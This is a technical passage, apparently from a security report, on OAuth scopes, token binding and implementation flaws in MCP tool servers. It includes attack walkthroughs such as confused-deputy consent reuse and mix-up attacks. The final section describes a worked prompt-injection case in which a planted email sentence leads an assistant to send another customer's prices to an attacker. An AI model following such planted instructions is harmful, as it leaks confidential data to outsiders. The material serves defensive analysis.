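Because the scope catalogue is coarse, step-up authorization can delay the request for a broad scope but cannot narrow it. Reading an issue and writing one both need `repo`, so a user who approves the prompt for reading also approves writing issues and changing code. No second prompt appears when the assistant first creates an issue.

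How common step-up becomes will also depend partly on whether the software kits for building servers support it. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed in March that MCP's TypeScript kit let a server declare the scopes for each tool and check them before the tool runs. Developers would then not have to write the check themselves and risk getting it wrong.

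### When the assistant requests every advertised scope

The server should name a scope in its first challenge but does not have to. If it names none, the assistant should request every scope in `scopes_supported`. If that list is also missing, the assistant requests no scope, and the authorization server either applies its default or rejects the request.

In the Acme example, the fallback could produce a request for all five scopes. The account manager would approve one consent screen and see no more prompts. The assistant would never receive an `insufficient_scope` reply, because its first token would already allow it to send, delete and edit.

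The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of nearly the same sequence, in which a server exposes every scope, an assistant requests them all, and an attacker steals the resulting token. The rules try to prevent this by defining `scopes_supported` as the smallest set of scopes needed for basic functions. With such a list, the fallback would request only `mail:read`.

But the assistant cannot tell a minimal list from a complete one, and a developer could easily take "supported" to mean every scope the server understands. The guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. The fallback is safe only when the developer has kept the list short, and a developer that careful about scopes would probably have named one in the challenge.

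There is still a reasonable argument for the fallback. A general-purpose assistant connects to services its developer has never seen, so the developer cannot know whether `records:edit` is needed or too risky to request from a given service. If the assistant requested too few scopes and the server did not support step-up, tools would fail with no obvious remedy. Requesting every scope leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user.

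That argument is stronger where the authorization server lets the user deselect permissions, or removes some under its own rules, than where the consent screen is all-or-nothing. Even if each scope had a tick box, the account manager would have to predict what she will ask for over the coming months.

Assistants could do more to limit the scopes they request. *Add ScopeSelectorDelegate to enhance OAuth options for scope filtering* (halllo, 2026) proposed a change to MCP's C# SDK in May that would let an assistant request only some of the advertised scopes. A company that builds an assistant for summarising mail could then leave out `mail:delete` for all its users. The developer would need to know the service well enough to choose the right scopes, so this suits an assistant made for one job better than a general one.

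### Why permissions accumulate and what removes them

At each step-up, the assistant requests the scopes in the new challenge along with all the scopes it requested before. The requested set therefore never shrinks, even if the user rarely needs the older permissions.

The rule prevents repeated approval prompts. If the assistant requested only `notes:add`, its new token might no longer cover reading mail. The next search would then trigger another prompt, as would the next note, and the account manager would keep approving the same two permissions in turn. Combining the sets also means that the tool server does not have to keep track of which permissions each assistant already has.

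The instruction to keep earlier scopes is a recent addition to the section on choosing scopes. The same passage in Model Context Protocol (2025) told assistants to treat the scopes named in a challenge as authoritative for the current request, but did not tell them to include older ones.

Suppose the account manager connects in February for the Acme task, asks the assistant to clear out old newsletters in March, sends one reply through it in April and corrects a customer's address in May. By June her token covers all five scopes, just as it would have under the fallback. When she asks for another summary, the model can delete and send mail while it reads a client's messages.

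Step-up protects her best while the connection is new. In February, an instruction to forward the thread, hidden in an Acme message, would have triggered a consent prompt for `mail:send`. Being asked to allow sending during a summary might have made her suspicious. In June, the same instruction triggers no prompt because she approved sending two months earlier for a different reason.

An assistant may also request a scope again after the user refuses it. In one passage, Model Context Protocol has the assistant keep scopes that the user previously *granted*, but the step-up instructions refer to scopes the assistant previously *requested*. An assistant that follows the second wording could ask for `mail:delete` again whenever it needs another permission, even though the account manager had declined it. The security guidance recommends remembering recent refusals, which would prevent the assistant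 from repeating a failed request but does not clearly remove the refused scope from later requests.

The July rules contain no matching procedure for giving scopes back. They do leave room for one, since the guidance advises servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes and allows authorization servers to issue fewer than the assistant requests. In practice, permission can shrink in four ways:

- **A narrower renewal.** The assistant can renew its access token with fewer scopes, but the refresh token keeps its original ones, so this helps only against a thief who takes just the access token.
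- **A fresh, smaller authorisation.** The assistant can send the user through consent again with a shorter list. The older token may go on working until it expires or someone revokes it. GitHub, for example, revokes an old token automatically only after an application has created more than ten for the same user with the same scopes.
- **A change in the account settings.** The user can revoke the connection or, at some providers, edit its scopes. She has to remember that it exists.
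- **Expiry of the refresh token.** The assistant must then ask again, though it may ask for everything it had before.

Some authorization servers also remove redundant scopes. If an application asks GitHub for both `user` and `user:email`, GitHub keeps only `user`, which includes the other, so the token lists fewer scopes but gives the same access.

An assistant could remove unused permissions without waiting for the user. It already has a record of which tools it has called, so it could drop any scope unused for 30 days by obtaining a smaller grant and revoking the old one. If it dropped the scope for deleting mail, the user would see an extra prompt the next time she deleted mail. This is probably the most useful addition an assistant's developer could make, because scopes accumulate from the assistant's own record of past requests.

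### Read-only modes and the tools a server shows

An assistant that only needs to read can use a read-only token or, on some servers, a read-only mode. With a token that carries only `gmail.readonly`, Google refuses any attempt to change the mailbox, whoever makes the call. A read-only mode makes the tool server withhold its write tools without changing the token's permissions.

GitHub's server has a read-only mode. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide* says users turn it on with a request header or a separate web address, and GitHub's own guide says it overrides any write tool the user has enabled by name. The mode stops a mistaken or misled model from changing anything through that connection. But a thief who copied an OAuth token with the `repo` scope could still use it to write by leaving out the header.

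Settings that choose which tools appear have the same weakness, because they don't narrow the token's permissions. GitHub (2025) lets users enable single tools as well as groups, so a user could include a tool for reading files and leave out the one for proposing a code change. GitHub's stated reasons for limiting groups are that the model chooses better from a short list and has less text to process. Removing a tool also helps security, because it removes one thing a misled model can do.

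The visible tool list can also overstate what a token permits. The server hides tools that the scopes of GitHub's older personal tokens do not cover, but with the newer fine-grained tokens it shows every tool, and GitHub rejects calls that the token does not permit.

Neither form of read-only access protects secrets, because the assistant can still expose anything it can read. Read-only access is a good default for research and summaries because it prevents deletion and unwanted edits. Limiting which items the assistant can reach does more to protect confidentiality.

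### Selected repositories, files and folders

A per-resource grant lists the items an application may use. GitHub Apps support this for repositories. According to the GitHub set-up guide from MintMCP, which sells connections between assistants and business software, an app installed on selected repositories can reach only those, whichever tools the user enables. Each user's own rights still apply, so the assistant can reach only repositories that are both accessible to the user and selected by the organisation.

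If an organisation with 200 repositories granted access to only two, it would cut the number within reach by 99%. Because GitHub, not the tool server, enforces this limit, it applies to both a misled model and a thief with a stolen token. Either could still do damage in the two selected repositories, so the choice of repositories matters.

A second scope can cancel this benefit. For example, Google's guide to its Workspace servers lists `drive.file`, which covers only files that the user creates with an application or opens with it, alongside `drive.readonly`, which permits reading everything in the user's Drive. An application granted both can read the whole Drive, although it can change only the files that `drive.file` covers.

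Dropping `drive.readonly` would limit reading too, but the assistant could then search only documents the user had already selected. People often use an assistant because they do not know where something is. A user who asks for "the latest Acme contract" needs either a search across many files or a folder that reliably contains it.

Gmail has no scope that limits access to a single label or folder. It does have narrow scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. These scopes let an add-on view messages only while the user is running or interacting with it. A remote tool server runs outside Gmail, so it needs the ordinary scopes, but the add-on scopes show that a provider can tie access to what the user is doing.

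If the mail provider offered a folder limit, and the Acme folder held 200 messages, the assistant could read those and add notes to one customer record. The number of permitted pairs would fall from 35,000 to 201, and the task needs 13 of them. This would be a far greater reduction than separating reading from deleting, and it would also keep the other 29,800 messages from a thief.

Limiting access to selected items works best when the job has stable boundaries, such as one client or one code project. Someone has to keep the selection up to date, because new repositories and misfiled messages fall outside it. For an assistant that answers questions about everything a company does, any selection broad enough to be useful may include most of what the company wanted to protect.

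### Token lifetimes and scheduled revocation

A one-hour access token limits access to an hour only if nobody renews it. An assistant that runs as a web application gets no refresh token from Google unless it asks for offline access, so by default its user has to sign in again about every hour. Google's guides cover these hourly prompts under troubleshooting and explain how to stop them with a refresh token.

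MCP separates this decision from the choice of other scopes. A tool server should not request `offline_access`, the scope associated with refresh tokens, because it does not need lasting access to answer a request. The assistant may request it, and the authorization server decides whether to grant it. In practice, the assistant's developer first chooses whether to request it, and most would understandably do so because an eight-hour day could otherwise mean eight logins. For a connection used once a week, logging in each time would be a small inconvenience and would avoid the need to keep a refresh token.

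A grant can also be narrow in scope but still long-lived. Slack's sample MCP app requests two scopes on the user's behalf, for posting messages and writing shared documents, but turns off token rotation, which would replace lasting tokens with expiring ones. A sample needs to be simple to run, but a developer who copies this one into a real product keeps the lasting tokens too.

Token expiry does little to stop fast copying, so it helps to combine it with other limits. Slack allows at least 50 thread reads a minute through its server. At that rate, a thief with a one-hour token could read 3,000 threads, which may be a small part of a large company's archive or all of a small team's. If the developer has set approved network addresses for an app, Slack also rejects calls from any other address. This kind of limit could have stopped the Drift thieves.

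Scheduled revocation limits how long forgotten connections last. GitHub recommends regularly reviewing authorised applications and removing those that haven't been used in a while. People forget to do this, so a company may prefer to revoke every connection at fixed intervals. With a 90-day schedule, a refresh token stolen at a random moment would work for 45 days on average and 90 at most. A 30-day schedule would cut the average to 15 days.

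Revoking a connection can also undo the accumulation of scopes, provided the assistant clears its record of earlier requests. If it keeps the record, it may request all five scopes again, and the account manager may approve them out of habit. A company that revokes connections on a schedule should check which scopes the assistant requests when people reconnect.

Broad tokens are harder to revoke. According to the MCP guidance, revoking a token with every privilege interrupts all the work that depends on it. If mail, code and customer records share one connection, an administrator who suspects a problem with mail has to cut off all three, and may hesitate. Google runs a separate server for each Workspace product, so an administrator can disconnect mail without disconnecting documents.

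### Separate connections for reading and writing

A user can also keep separate connections for reading and writing. The account manager might keep a `mail:read` connection in place and add a second one, with `notes:add`, only while she updates customer records. If she connected the second for one hour a week and then revoked it, its token would be useless to anyone who stole it on another day.

The read and write connections need separate tokens, just as GitHub recommends different personal tokens for different projects. Connecting twice to one server through OAuth may not be enough, because an assistant that keeps a single list of scopes for that server could merge the two sets the next time it requests more scopes. If one connection uses GitHub's read-only address but both use the same `repo` token, this separates the tools without reducing the risk from a stolen token.

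The protection from separate tokens also depends on where they are stored and when the model can use them. If one operator stores both, a single break-in exposes both. Separate tokens also do little against prompt injection if both connections are active in the same conversation, and Slack advises caution about using other MCP servers at the same time as its own. Separate conversations protect better, because the model that reads untrusted mail then has no writing tool. In the Acme task, however, the account manager would have to carry the summary from one conversation to the other herself.

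### The case for fewer prompts

Each of these limits adds a prompt, a setting or a manual step, and people who face too many prompts may stop reading them. An assistant connected to five servers with four scopes each would need five approvals if it requested all of each server's scopes at the start, but could need 20 if it requested each scope separately. If the user revoked all the connections every 90 days, separate requests would require about 80 approvals a year, compared with 20 for requesting everything at the start.

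Interruptions can also block unattended work, such as when an assistant running overnight gets a 403 reply that requires a person's approval. Anyone who relies on such work therefore has a good reason to grant the permissions in advance, preferably on a connection used only for that job.

Long lists of permissions can also put people off. The MCP guidance says one risk of broad scopes is that users may decline such lists, and Google says people more readily grant access that is limited and clearly described. Neither gives figures, so it is unclear how often a short, well-timed prompt leads to a better decision than one long list.

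MCP lets the server set how many scopes a challenge includes and describes three options. The smallest includes only the scopes the current operation needs. The recommended option adds related scopes that people commonly use together. The largest also adds any scopes the assistant is expected to need soon. This is hard to distinguish from bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, which the same page of guidance lists as a mistake.

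The recommended size suits permissions with similar consequences. A server could reasonably request permission to read and add notes in a single prompt, since someone who adds a note often wants to check it. Sending, deleting and sharing should each have their own prompt, because they can cause harm that is hard to undo and users need them less often. Even then, each consent prompt appears only once, which is one reason Google also asks for approval of individual sensitive actions such as sending an email.

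### What narrow scopes cannot express

A token either has a scope or does not. For Google's drafting tool, the scope determines whether the assistant may create a draft, but the model fills in the recipients, text and attachments as arguments to each call. The same permission therefore covers a draft to Acme's buyer and a draft to a stranger with the whole contract attached.

More detailed scope names can narrow access, but the list grows long and still cannot express every limit. A customer-records service with 5,000 customers might define one scope for reading each customer's record and another for adding a note to it. That would make 10,000 scopes, and the list would change every time the company won or lost a customer. These scopes still would not limit the assistant to one note or restrict what the note contains. Limits of that kind have to apply to the arguments of each call.

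A scope also doesn't record why a call is made. If the account manager asks for a note on Acme's record, and a later message from Acme contains an instruction for the model to add a false one, both calls need `notes:add` and carry a valid token. The MCP guidance warns servers against relying on a token's scopes without doing their own authorization checks.

Scopes can also combine to allow something that isn't clear from their names. The account manager may have good reasons to let her assistant read and send mail, but together those permissions let it forward the Acme thread to anyone. Removing either scope would prevent that, though the assistant could then no longer read a client's question and send the reply she asked for.

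## How tokens pass between assistant, tool server and SaaS provider

A narrow scope limits what a token can do, but not who can obtain it or where it works. Using a third-party tool server involves two OAuth logins. One gives the account manager's assistant a server token for calling the tool server. The other gives the tool server an upstream token for accessing her mail.

Each login takes several messages between programs that different companies run, and an attacker who interferes with the sequence can gain the user's access. The defence is to bind items in these messages together, so that the program receiving one item checks that it belongs with another. For example, the program checks that a login code is being used by the assistant that requested it.

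### How the assistant gets its server token

Suppose she adds the tool server to a desktop assistant that has never contacted it. The assistant calls the tool server without a token. The tool server refuses the call and points the assistant to a metadata document listing the authorization servers it trusts. The assistant picks one and fetches that server's metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. It also records the authorization server's issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its official name.

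The assistant then needs a client ID, by which the authorization server recognises it. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows three ways to get one:

- The developer or user arranges an ID with the authorization server in advance.
- The developer publishes a Client ID Metadata Document, a small file with the assistant's name and its redirect addresses, which are the addresses that may receive its login codes. The file's own web address is the client ID.
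- The assistant sends the same details to the authorization server, which issues an ID on the spot. This is dynamic client registration. MCP deprecated it in July 2026 but still allows it.

Anyone with a web domain can publish such a file, so it doesn't prove that an assistant is honest. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the file only identifies the application, and that the authorization server still has to decide whether to trust it.

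Next, the assistant opens the authorization server's page in the account manager's browser. Its request includes the client ID, a redirect address, the scopes, the address of the tool server and the scrambled one-time value described earlier, which is part of a technique called PKCE. Once she approves, the assistant receives a code at the redirect address and exchanges it, with the original one-time value, for the server token. The code should work only once.

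The contents of the server token might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tools.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "account-manager-17",
  "scope": "mail:read notes:add",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The token's fields give the issuer, audience, user, scopes and expiry time. Some authorization servers issue a random string instead, and the tool server queries them for these details.

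### How the tool server gets its upstream token

In the second login, the tool server is the client and the mail provider runs the authorization server. The tool server's operator has usually registered a client ID with the provider in advance.

Zhou and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the second login happens during the first. The account manager's browser goes from the tool server's login page to the mail provider, where she approves the tool server, and then back through the tool server to the assistant. The tool server therefore has to record which assistant's login it was handling.

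Some tool servers write this routing information into a field that travels through the browser. If they don't check the field when it comes back, an attacker can alter it and redirect the final code. It is safer to keep the information on the server and send only a random reference to it.

The tool server also has to file the upstream token under the right user. Across the two logins, these are the main items that have to match:

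| Step | What must match | What a mismatch can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The metadata and the authorization server it names | The assistant sends credentials to an impostor |
| Registration | The client ID and its redirect addresses | Codes go to an attacker's address |
| Consent | The approval, the assistant and the user's browser | A different assistant benefits from her approval |
| Code exchange | The code and the one-time value | A thief redeems an intercepted code |
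| Calls to the tool server | The server token and the tool server's address | A token for one service works at another |
| Upstream login | The provider's reply and the login that led to it | The code reaches the wrong assistant |
| Calls to the SaaS provider | The upstream token and the user in the server token | One user receives another's data |

### Shared client IDs and skipped consent

A tool server often has a single client ID at the SaaS provider, so the provider treats all the assistants that use the server as one application. Once a user has approved that application, some providers store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen the next time.

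This is dangerous if the tool server also lets any new assistant register itself. An attacker can register an assistant with a redirect address they control and persuade the account manager to follow its login link. Her mail provider recognises the tool server she approved months ago and shows no consent screen. The tool server then sends a code for her account to the attacker's address. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and has the matching one-time value.

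The tool server here is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. It uses the approval she gave for one assistant on behalf of another.

The fix is per-client consent. The Model Context Protocol requires such a server to keep a list of the assistants each user has approved, and to show its own consent page for any other assistant before sending the user's browser to the provider. The page must name the assistant, the upstream scopes and the redirect address. This adds one screen for each new assistant, which seems a minor inconvenience for preventing a stranger from reusing the user's approval.

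GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes a vulnerability in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. It arose when developers connected FastMCP to a login service that doesn't support dynamic registration, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, so the FastMCP server acted as the authorization server for assistants.

A server that asks for consent must bind the approval to the browser that gave it, as well as to the assistant. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes another FastMCP flaw, in which the server asked for consent but did not check that the same browser completed the login. An attacker could approve their own assistant and then have a victim's browser finish the process.

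### Why a tool server must not forward the assistant's token

A tool server could avoid the second login by forwarding the assistant's token to the SaaS provider, a practice called token passthrough. The June 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already called it an anti-pattern, and the current rules forbid it.

Passthrough requires a token that works at the provider. A thief who copied that token from the account manager's laptop could call the provider directly and bypass any rate limits or checks at the tool server. The provider's logs might also attribute calls to the wrong program, which would make the theft harder to investigate. If the tool server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can use it as a relay for tokens stolen elsewhere.

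When the tool server and the SaaS provider use separate tokens, a thief who copies a user's tool server token can call only the tool server. If that token carries only the `mail:read` and `notes:add` scopes, an honest tool server will refuse a request to delete mail, even if its own token for the SaaS provider permits deletion. The operator can also block the stolen token without disconnecting the user's mailbox.

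The separation does not protect the upstream tokens if someone breaks into the operator's systems. It also makes the tool server responsible for enforcing the narrower limits, because the mail provider never receives the assistant's token.

### Tokens that work at the wrong service

Many companies use one authorization server for a large number of services. If a tool server checks only that a token is genuine and unexpired, it will accept tokens issued for any of those other services. A dishonest service could then reuse elsewhere a token that an assistant had sent it. Dissanayaka considers this the most common exploit against MCP authorization in production.

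Suppose a user has a separate token for each of ten services, and all ten services use the same scope names. Without audience checks, every token works at every service, giving 100 working combinations of token and service. Audience checks reduce these to ten, because each token works only at the service it was issued for. An attacker who breaks into the weakest service then can't use the tokens it receives to reach the user's data at the other nine.

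The assistant puts the tool server's address in a field called `resource`, both when it requests authorization and when it collects the token. The authorization server issues the token for that address, and the tool server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that tokens are tied to an address this way only if the authorization server supports it. The assistant must send the field whether or not it does.

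Issuing a token for the right audience and checking that audience can each fail separately. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69196*, FastMCP before version 2.14.2 did not properly follow the `resource` field and issued the token for a base address from its own settings. If several tool servers shared that base address, a token for one could have worked on the others even though each server checked the audience.

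The tool server also needs to check that a token came from the expected issuer. OSV's *CVE-2026-11718* describes a flaw in Google's MCP toolbox, which skipped this check when a login service's reply left out the optional issuer field. The toolbox could then accept a token from an unintended issuer.

### Codes sent to the wrong authorization server

An ordinary application logs in through a few authorization servers chosen by its developer. An assistant uses whichever ones its tool servers specify, so a user who adds five tool servers may also add five authorization servers, and one of them may be hostile.

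In a mix-up attack, a hostile authorization server gets the assistant to send it a code that an honest server issued. The attacker can then try to redeem the code at the honest server. PKCE may not prevent this, because the assistant also sends the attacker the original one-time value along with the code.

The fix is issuer validation. The authorization server adds its issuer identifier to the reply that carries the code, and the assistant compares this with the identifier it recorded at the start. If they differ by even one character, the assistant must discard the reply and must not send the code on.

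MCP made this check mandatory for assistants in July 2026, but it still only recommends that authorization servers include the identifier. If a server has announced that it includes the identifier, the assistant must reject a reply without it. If the server has made no such announcement, the assistant is to proceed without the identifier. An honest authorization server that has not adopted the newer standard therefore leaves its users exposed to this attack. The MCP project expects a later revision to make the identifier compulsory.

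The gap was public before the rule changed. The security researcher felixbillieres reported it to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate because the MCP project already had a public proposal to make the check mandatory.

Assistants must also keep the credentials from each registration separate. If a tool server switches to a new authorization server, the assistant has to register again instead of sending its old client ID and secret to the new one. This does not apply to Client ID Metadata Documents, because their web addresses are public and work at any authorization server that supports them.

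Issuer validation depends on the assistant having recorded the right identifier. A hostile tool server might supply metadata that names the honest authorization server but gives the attacker's address as the token endpoint. The names would match, but the assistant would send the authorization code to the attacker. The assistant therefore has to confirm that the metadata belongs to the authorization server it names. The official Python kit did not always make this check.

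### Tying a token to a key with DPoP

Even when all these checks work, a thief can use a copied bearer token at the service it was issued for. A sender-constrained token works only for a program that can also prove it holds a particular cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe one way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*.

The assistant creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it sends a short message signed with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The assistant then signs a new proof for every request, covering the request type, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The tool server accepts the request only if the proof is valid and the key matches the token.

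A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce these proofs. DPoP also prevents a dishonest tool server from taking a token it has received and using it at another service, because the server never gets the private key. Fett and colleagues argue that DPoP is more robust than audience restriction, which they say has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments." MCP has nevertheless relied on audience restriction. Its July 2026 rules require bearer tokens and do not list DPoP among the standards they build on.

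DPoP leaves several of the dangers in the Acme example in place:

- Malicious code running inside the assistant can use the key to sign its own requests. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker, unless the tool server requires each proof to contain a fresh value that the server has chosen.
- A thief who copies both the token and the private key can do whatever the assistant could. An operator that stored its upstream tokens and keys in one database would gain little.
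- If a hidden instruction misleads the model, the assistant signs the resulting call as it would any other.
- The proof does not cover the arguments of a tool call. MCP calls normally go to one address as the same type of request, so a proof for reading a message differs from a proof for deleting one only in details such as the time and the unique number. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to keep the contents unchanged.

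For remote tool servers, DPoP would probably help most with upstream tokens, since a single operator may hold thousands of them. The SaaS provider would have to support DPoP, and the operator would have to keep the keys where an intruder could not copy them, such as in dedicated hardware. An intruder in control of the running server could still make calls through it, but only until the operator shut them out.

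### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

MCP began mainly as a way to connect local tools, and its first version had no mandatory authentication for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues trace the rules up to November 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the July 2026 additions:

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No mandatory authentication for remote servers |
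| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote connections; PKCE for assistants; dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Tool servers name their authorization servers; `resource` field and audience checks |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred to dynamic registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Issuer validation; credentials bound to the authorization server that issued them; dynamic registration deprecated |

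Authorization as a whole is still optional in the July 2026 rules, so a remote server that requires no login can conform to the protocol. The project keeps deprecated features for at least 12 months, so dynamic registration will remain available until at least July 2027.

The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions, in which a server used a session ID to link a series of requests. A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues its own reference, such as a shopping cart number, and the assistant sends it back as an ordinary argument. The server must not treat that reference as proof of identity. It should store the reference with the user's ID from the verified token, so that someone who guesses the reference cannot open another user's cart.

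Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new MCP specification shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale also reports that all four of the project's main software kits supported it by the end of its first day. Developers could therefore start using it quickly, but this doesn't show whether they implemented every check correctly.

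### Zhou and colleagues' tests of live servers

The study by Zhou and colleagues, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, is the best available evidence on how often these checks fail. The researchers found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines, then narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Candidate addresses | 28,715 |
| Live remote MCP servers | 7,973 |
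| Servers using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers advertising dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Servers tested in depth | 119 |

The researchers removed most of the last group's candidates because they were duplicates, failed to connect or belonged to companies with strict access controls. They then connected to the remaining 119 with a common coding assistant and their own accounts, recorded the login traffic and sent altered requests to see which the servers accepted. Their tool raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 flaws after checking each alert by hand.

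All 119 servers had at least one:

| Flaw | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Let a new assistant register any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Allowed a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
| Did not show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepted a changed redirect address during login | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 | 10.1% |
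| Required PKCE in the first login but left it out of the second | 12 | 10.1% |
| Failed to protect routing information between the two logins | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepted the same code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| Had weak protection against forged logins | 3 | 2.5% |

(These counts add up to 335, slightly more than the study's total of 325.)

The 95.8% in the first row applies only to servers with open registration, not to remote servers in general, because the researchers could test only those. Dynamic registration is also meant to be somewhat open, so that an unfamiliar assistant can connect. An attacker who registers a redirect address still has to persuade a user to follow a link and, in most cases, to approve the request.

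The flaws are more serious in combination. The user's best chance of spotting a false assistant is the redirect address on the consent page, and 72 servers did not show it. Client ID Metadata Documents, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, would not fully solve this problem. They tie an assistant to a web domain but can't prevent another program on the user's machine from impersonating a desktop assistant that receives its codes there, so the consent page still has to show where the code will go.

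Of the 119 servers, 81 had delegated access to an external service, so an attacker who took over a user's connection could often reach an account on that service too. Flaws in the link between the two logins affected 18 servers, which is 15% of the sample and 22% of the 81 servers where such a flaw was possible.

OAuth was often badly implemented before MCP existed. An earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 OAuth providers, and PKCE could be weakened at 43% of the providers that supported it. The finding that every MCP server had a flaw is therefore less surprising. The 68% with weak PKCE looks worse than the earlier 43%, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

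The study tests only how an outsider could attack the login process. It assumes that the tool server, the authorization server, the SaaS provider and the user's device are all honest and uncompromised, so a server with no flaws in these tests could still be run by someone who sells its users' email. The study reports no thefts, only weaknesses that could allow them. The researchers did not take over real accounts, and they disclosed the weaknesses to the affected companies.

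The researchers found one company's internal customer-records server among the 40.55% of live servers that had no authentication. The server did not require a token, so anyone could connect and, without exploiting a token flaw, query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) later reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers lacked authentication. This count used a server directory instead of an internet scan, so the difference from the earlier figure does not show that the problem grew.

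### Flaws in the official Python and TypeScript kits

Most developers don't write the login process themselves. They use a software kit, and a missing check in a kit can affect every application built on it. In 2026 the MCP project fixed several such flaws in its Python and TypeScript kits:

| Kit | Flaw | Fixed in | Is updating enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Did not check who had opened a session | 1.27.2 | Yes |
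| Python | Could send login credentials to an attacker's server | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 | Not for automated logins |
| TypeScript | Did not check a token's audience | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | No, the developer must turn on the check |
| TypeScript | Could send one assistant's results to another | 2.3.0 | No, the developer must change the server's code |
| TypeScript | Could send credentials to another domain after a redirect | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | Yes, though exposed keys need replacing |

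*Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains the second Python flaw. When an assistant asked a malicious tool server where to log in, the SDK did not always verify the answer. It could then send the attacker the application's secret, the authorization code and the PKCE value. The user might notice nothing, because she approved the request on the genuine login page. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, showed in a test that the stolen items could produce a working token.

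The kit's issuer checks arrived on 7 September, 41 days after MCP made issuer validation mandatory. Developers of programs that log in without a person present also have to name the authorization server that the credentials belong to. Until they do, the update doesn't fix this flaw in those programs. Version 1.30.0 of the kit warns about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

The TypeScript kit's audience flaw lasted longer. MCP had required audience checks since June 2025, but the kit did not include one until October 2026. Developers could have written their own, and some probably did. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the new check is off by default and that turning it on takes two changes to the server's code. If a developer makes only the first change, the server rejects every request, so the mistake is easy to notice.

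Valid tokens did not protect against the flaw that mixed up results. The TypeScript kit matched each result to a request by number, and every assistant counted up from zero. If two assistants shared one connection object on the server, both could have a request number 3, and the server could send the account manager's messages to a stranger. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), published in February, describes the same kind of leak in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. The leak reappeared in the 2.x versions, and the project's own example code contained the unsafe pattern until the October fix, so developers who followed the examples may have copied the flaw.

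The Python session flaw was harder to exploit. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the kit served requests for a session without checking that they came from the user who had opened it. Session IDs were random, so an attacker had to find one, for example in a log, and also needed their own valid login. The corrected version records who opened each session. Servers that keep no sessions were not affected.

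After updating its kit, an operator can test its server by sending it an otherwise valid token issued for another service. If the server accepts the token, the audience check is still off. Customers can't easily run this test on someone else's server, but they can ask the operator whether it has run the test and which version of the kit it uses.

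## How hidden instructions misuse valid access

A tool server that checks every token correctly can still carry out a stranger's instructions if they reach the model, as in the forwarded Acme thread. SaaS accounts are especially exposed to prompt injection because people use them largely to receive emails, support tickets and shared documents from outsiders.

### A client's message that asks for another client's prices

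By June, in the earlier example, the account manager's token covered all five scopes. Suppose she now asks for a summary of the Acme thread, and one message contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants. It asks for the prices her company charges Birch, another customer. The attack takes four steps:

1. The assistant calls the tool that fetches the thread, and the tool server returns all 12 messages.
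2. The model reads her request and the messages together, and treats the planted sentence as part of its task.
3. The model calls the tool that opens Birch's customer record. (In this example, `records:edit` includes reading.)
4. The model calls the tool that sends email, with Birch's prices in the text and the attacker's address as the recipient.

The last two calls pass every check covered so far:

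| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and expiry | The right authorization server issued the token, and it is still valid | Pass |
| Audience | The token is for this tool server | Pass |
| Scope | The token covers opening records and sending mail | Pass |
| User's rights | The account manager may open Birch's record | Pass |
| DPoP, if in use | The caller holds the assistant's key | Pass |

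None of these checks establishes who wanted the call. The token proves that the account manager once authorised the assistant, but not that she asked for Birch's prices today.

The attack can fail at the second step, because models often detect a planted instruction and do not follow it. But the attacker can reword the email and try again with almost no effort.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

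- **Private data.** The assistant can read something the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content.** The attacker can put text in front of the model.
- **A way to send data out.** The assistant can do something that carries information to the attacker.

A mail connection with permission to read and send meets all three conditions by itself. Other connections meet only one each and look harmless when an administrator reviews them separately:

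| Tool server | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Inbox for public enquiries, read-only | No | Yes | No |
| Posting to a chat channel shared with clients | No | No | Yes |
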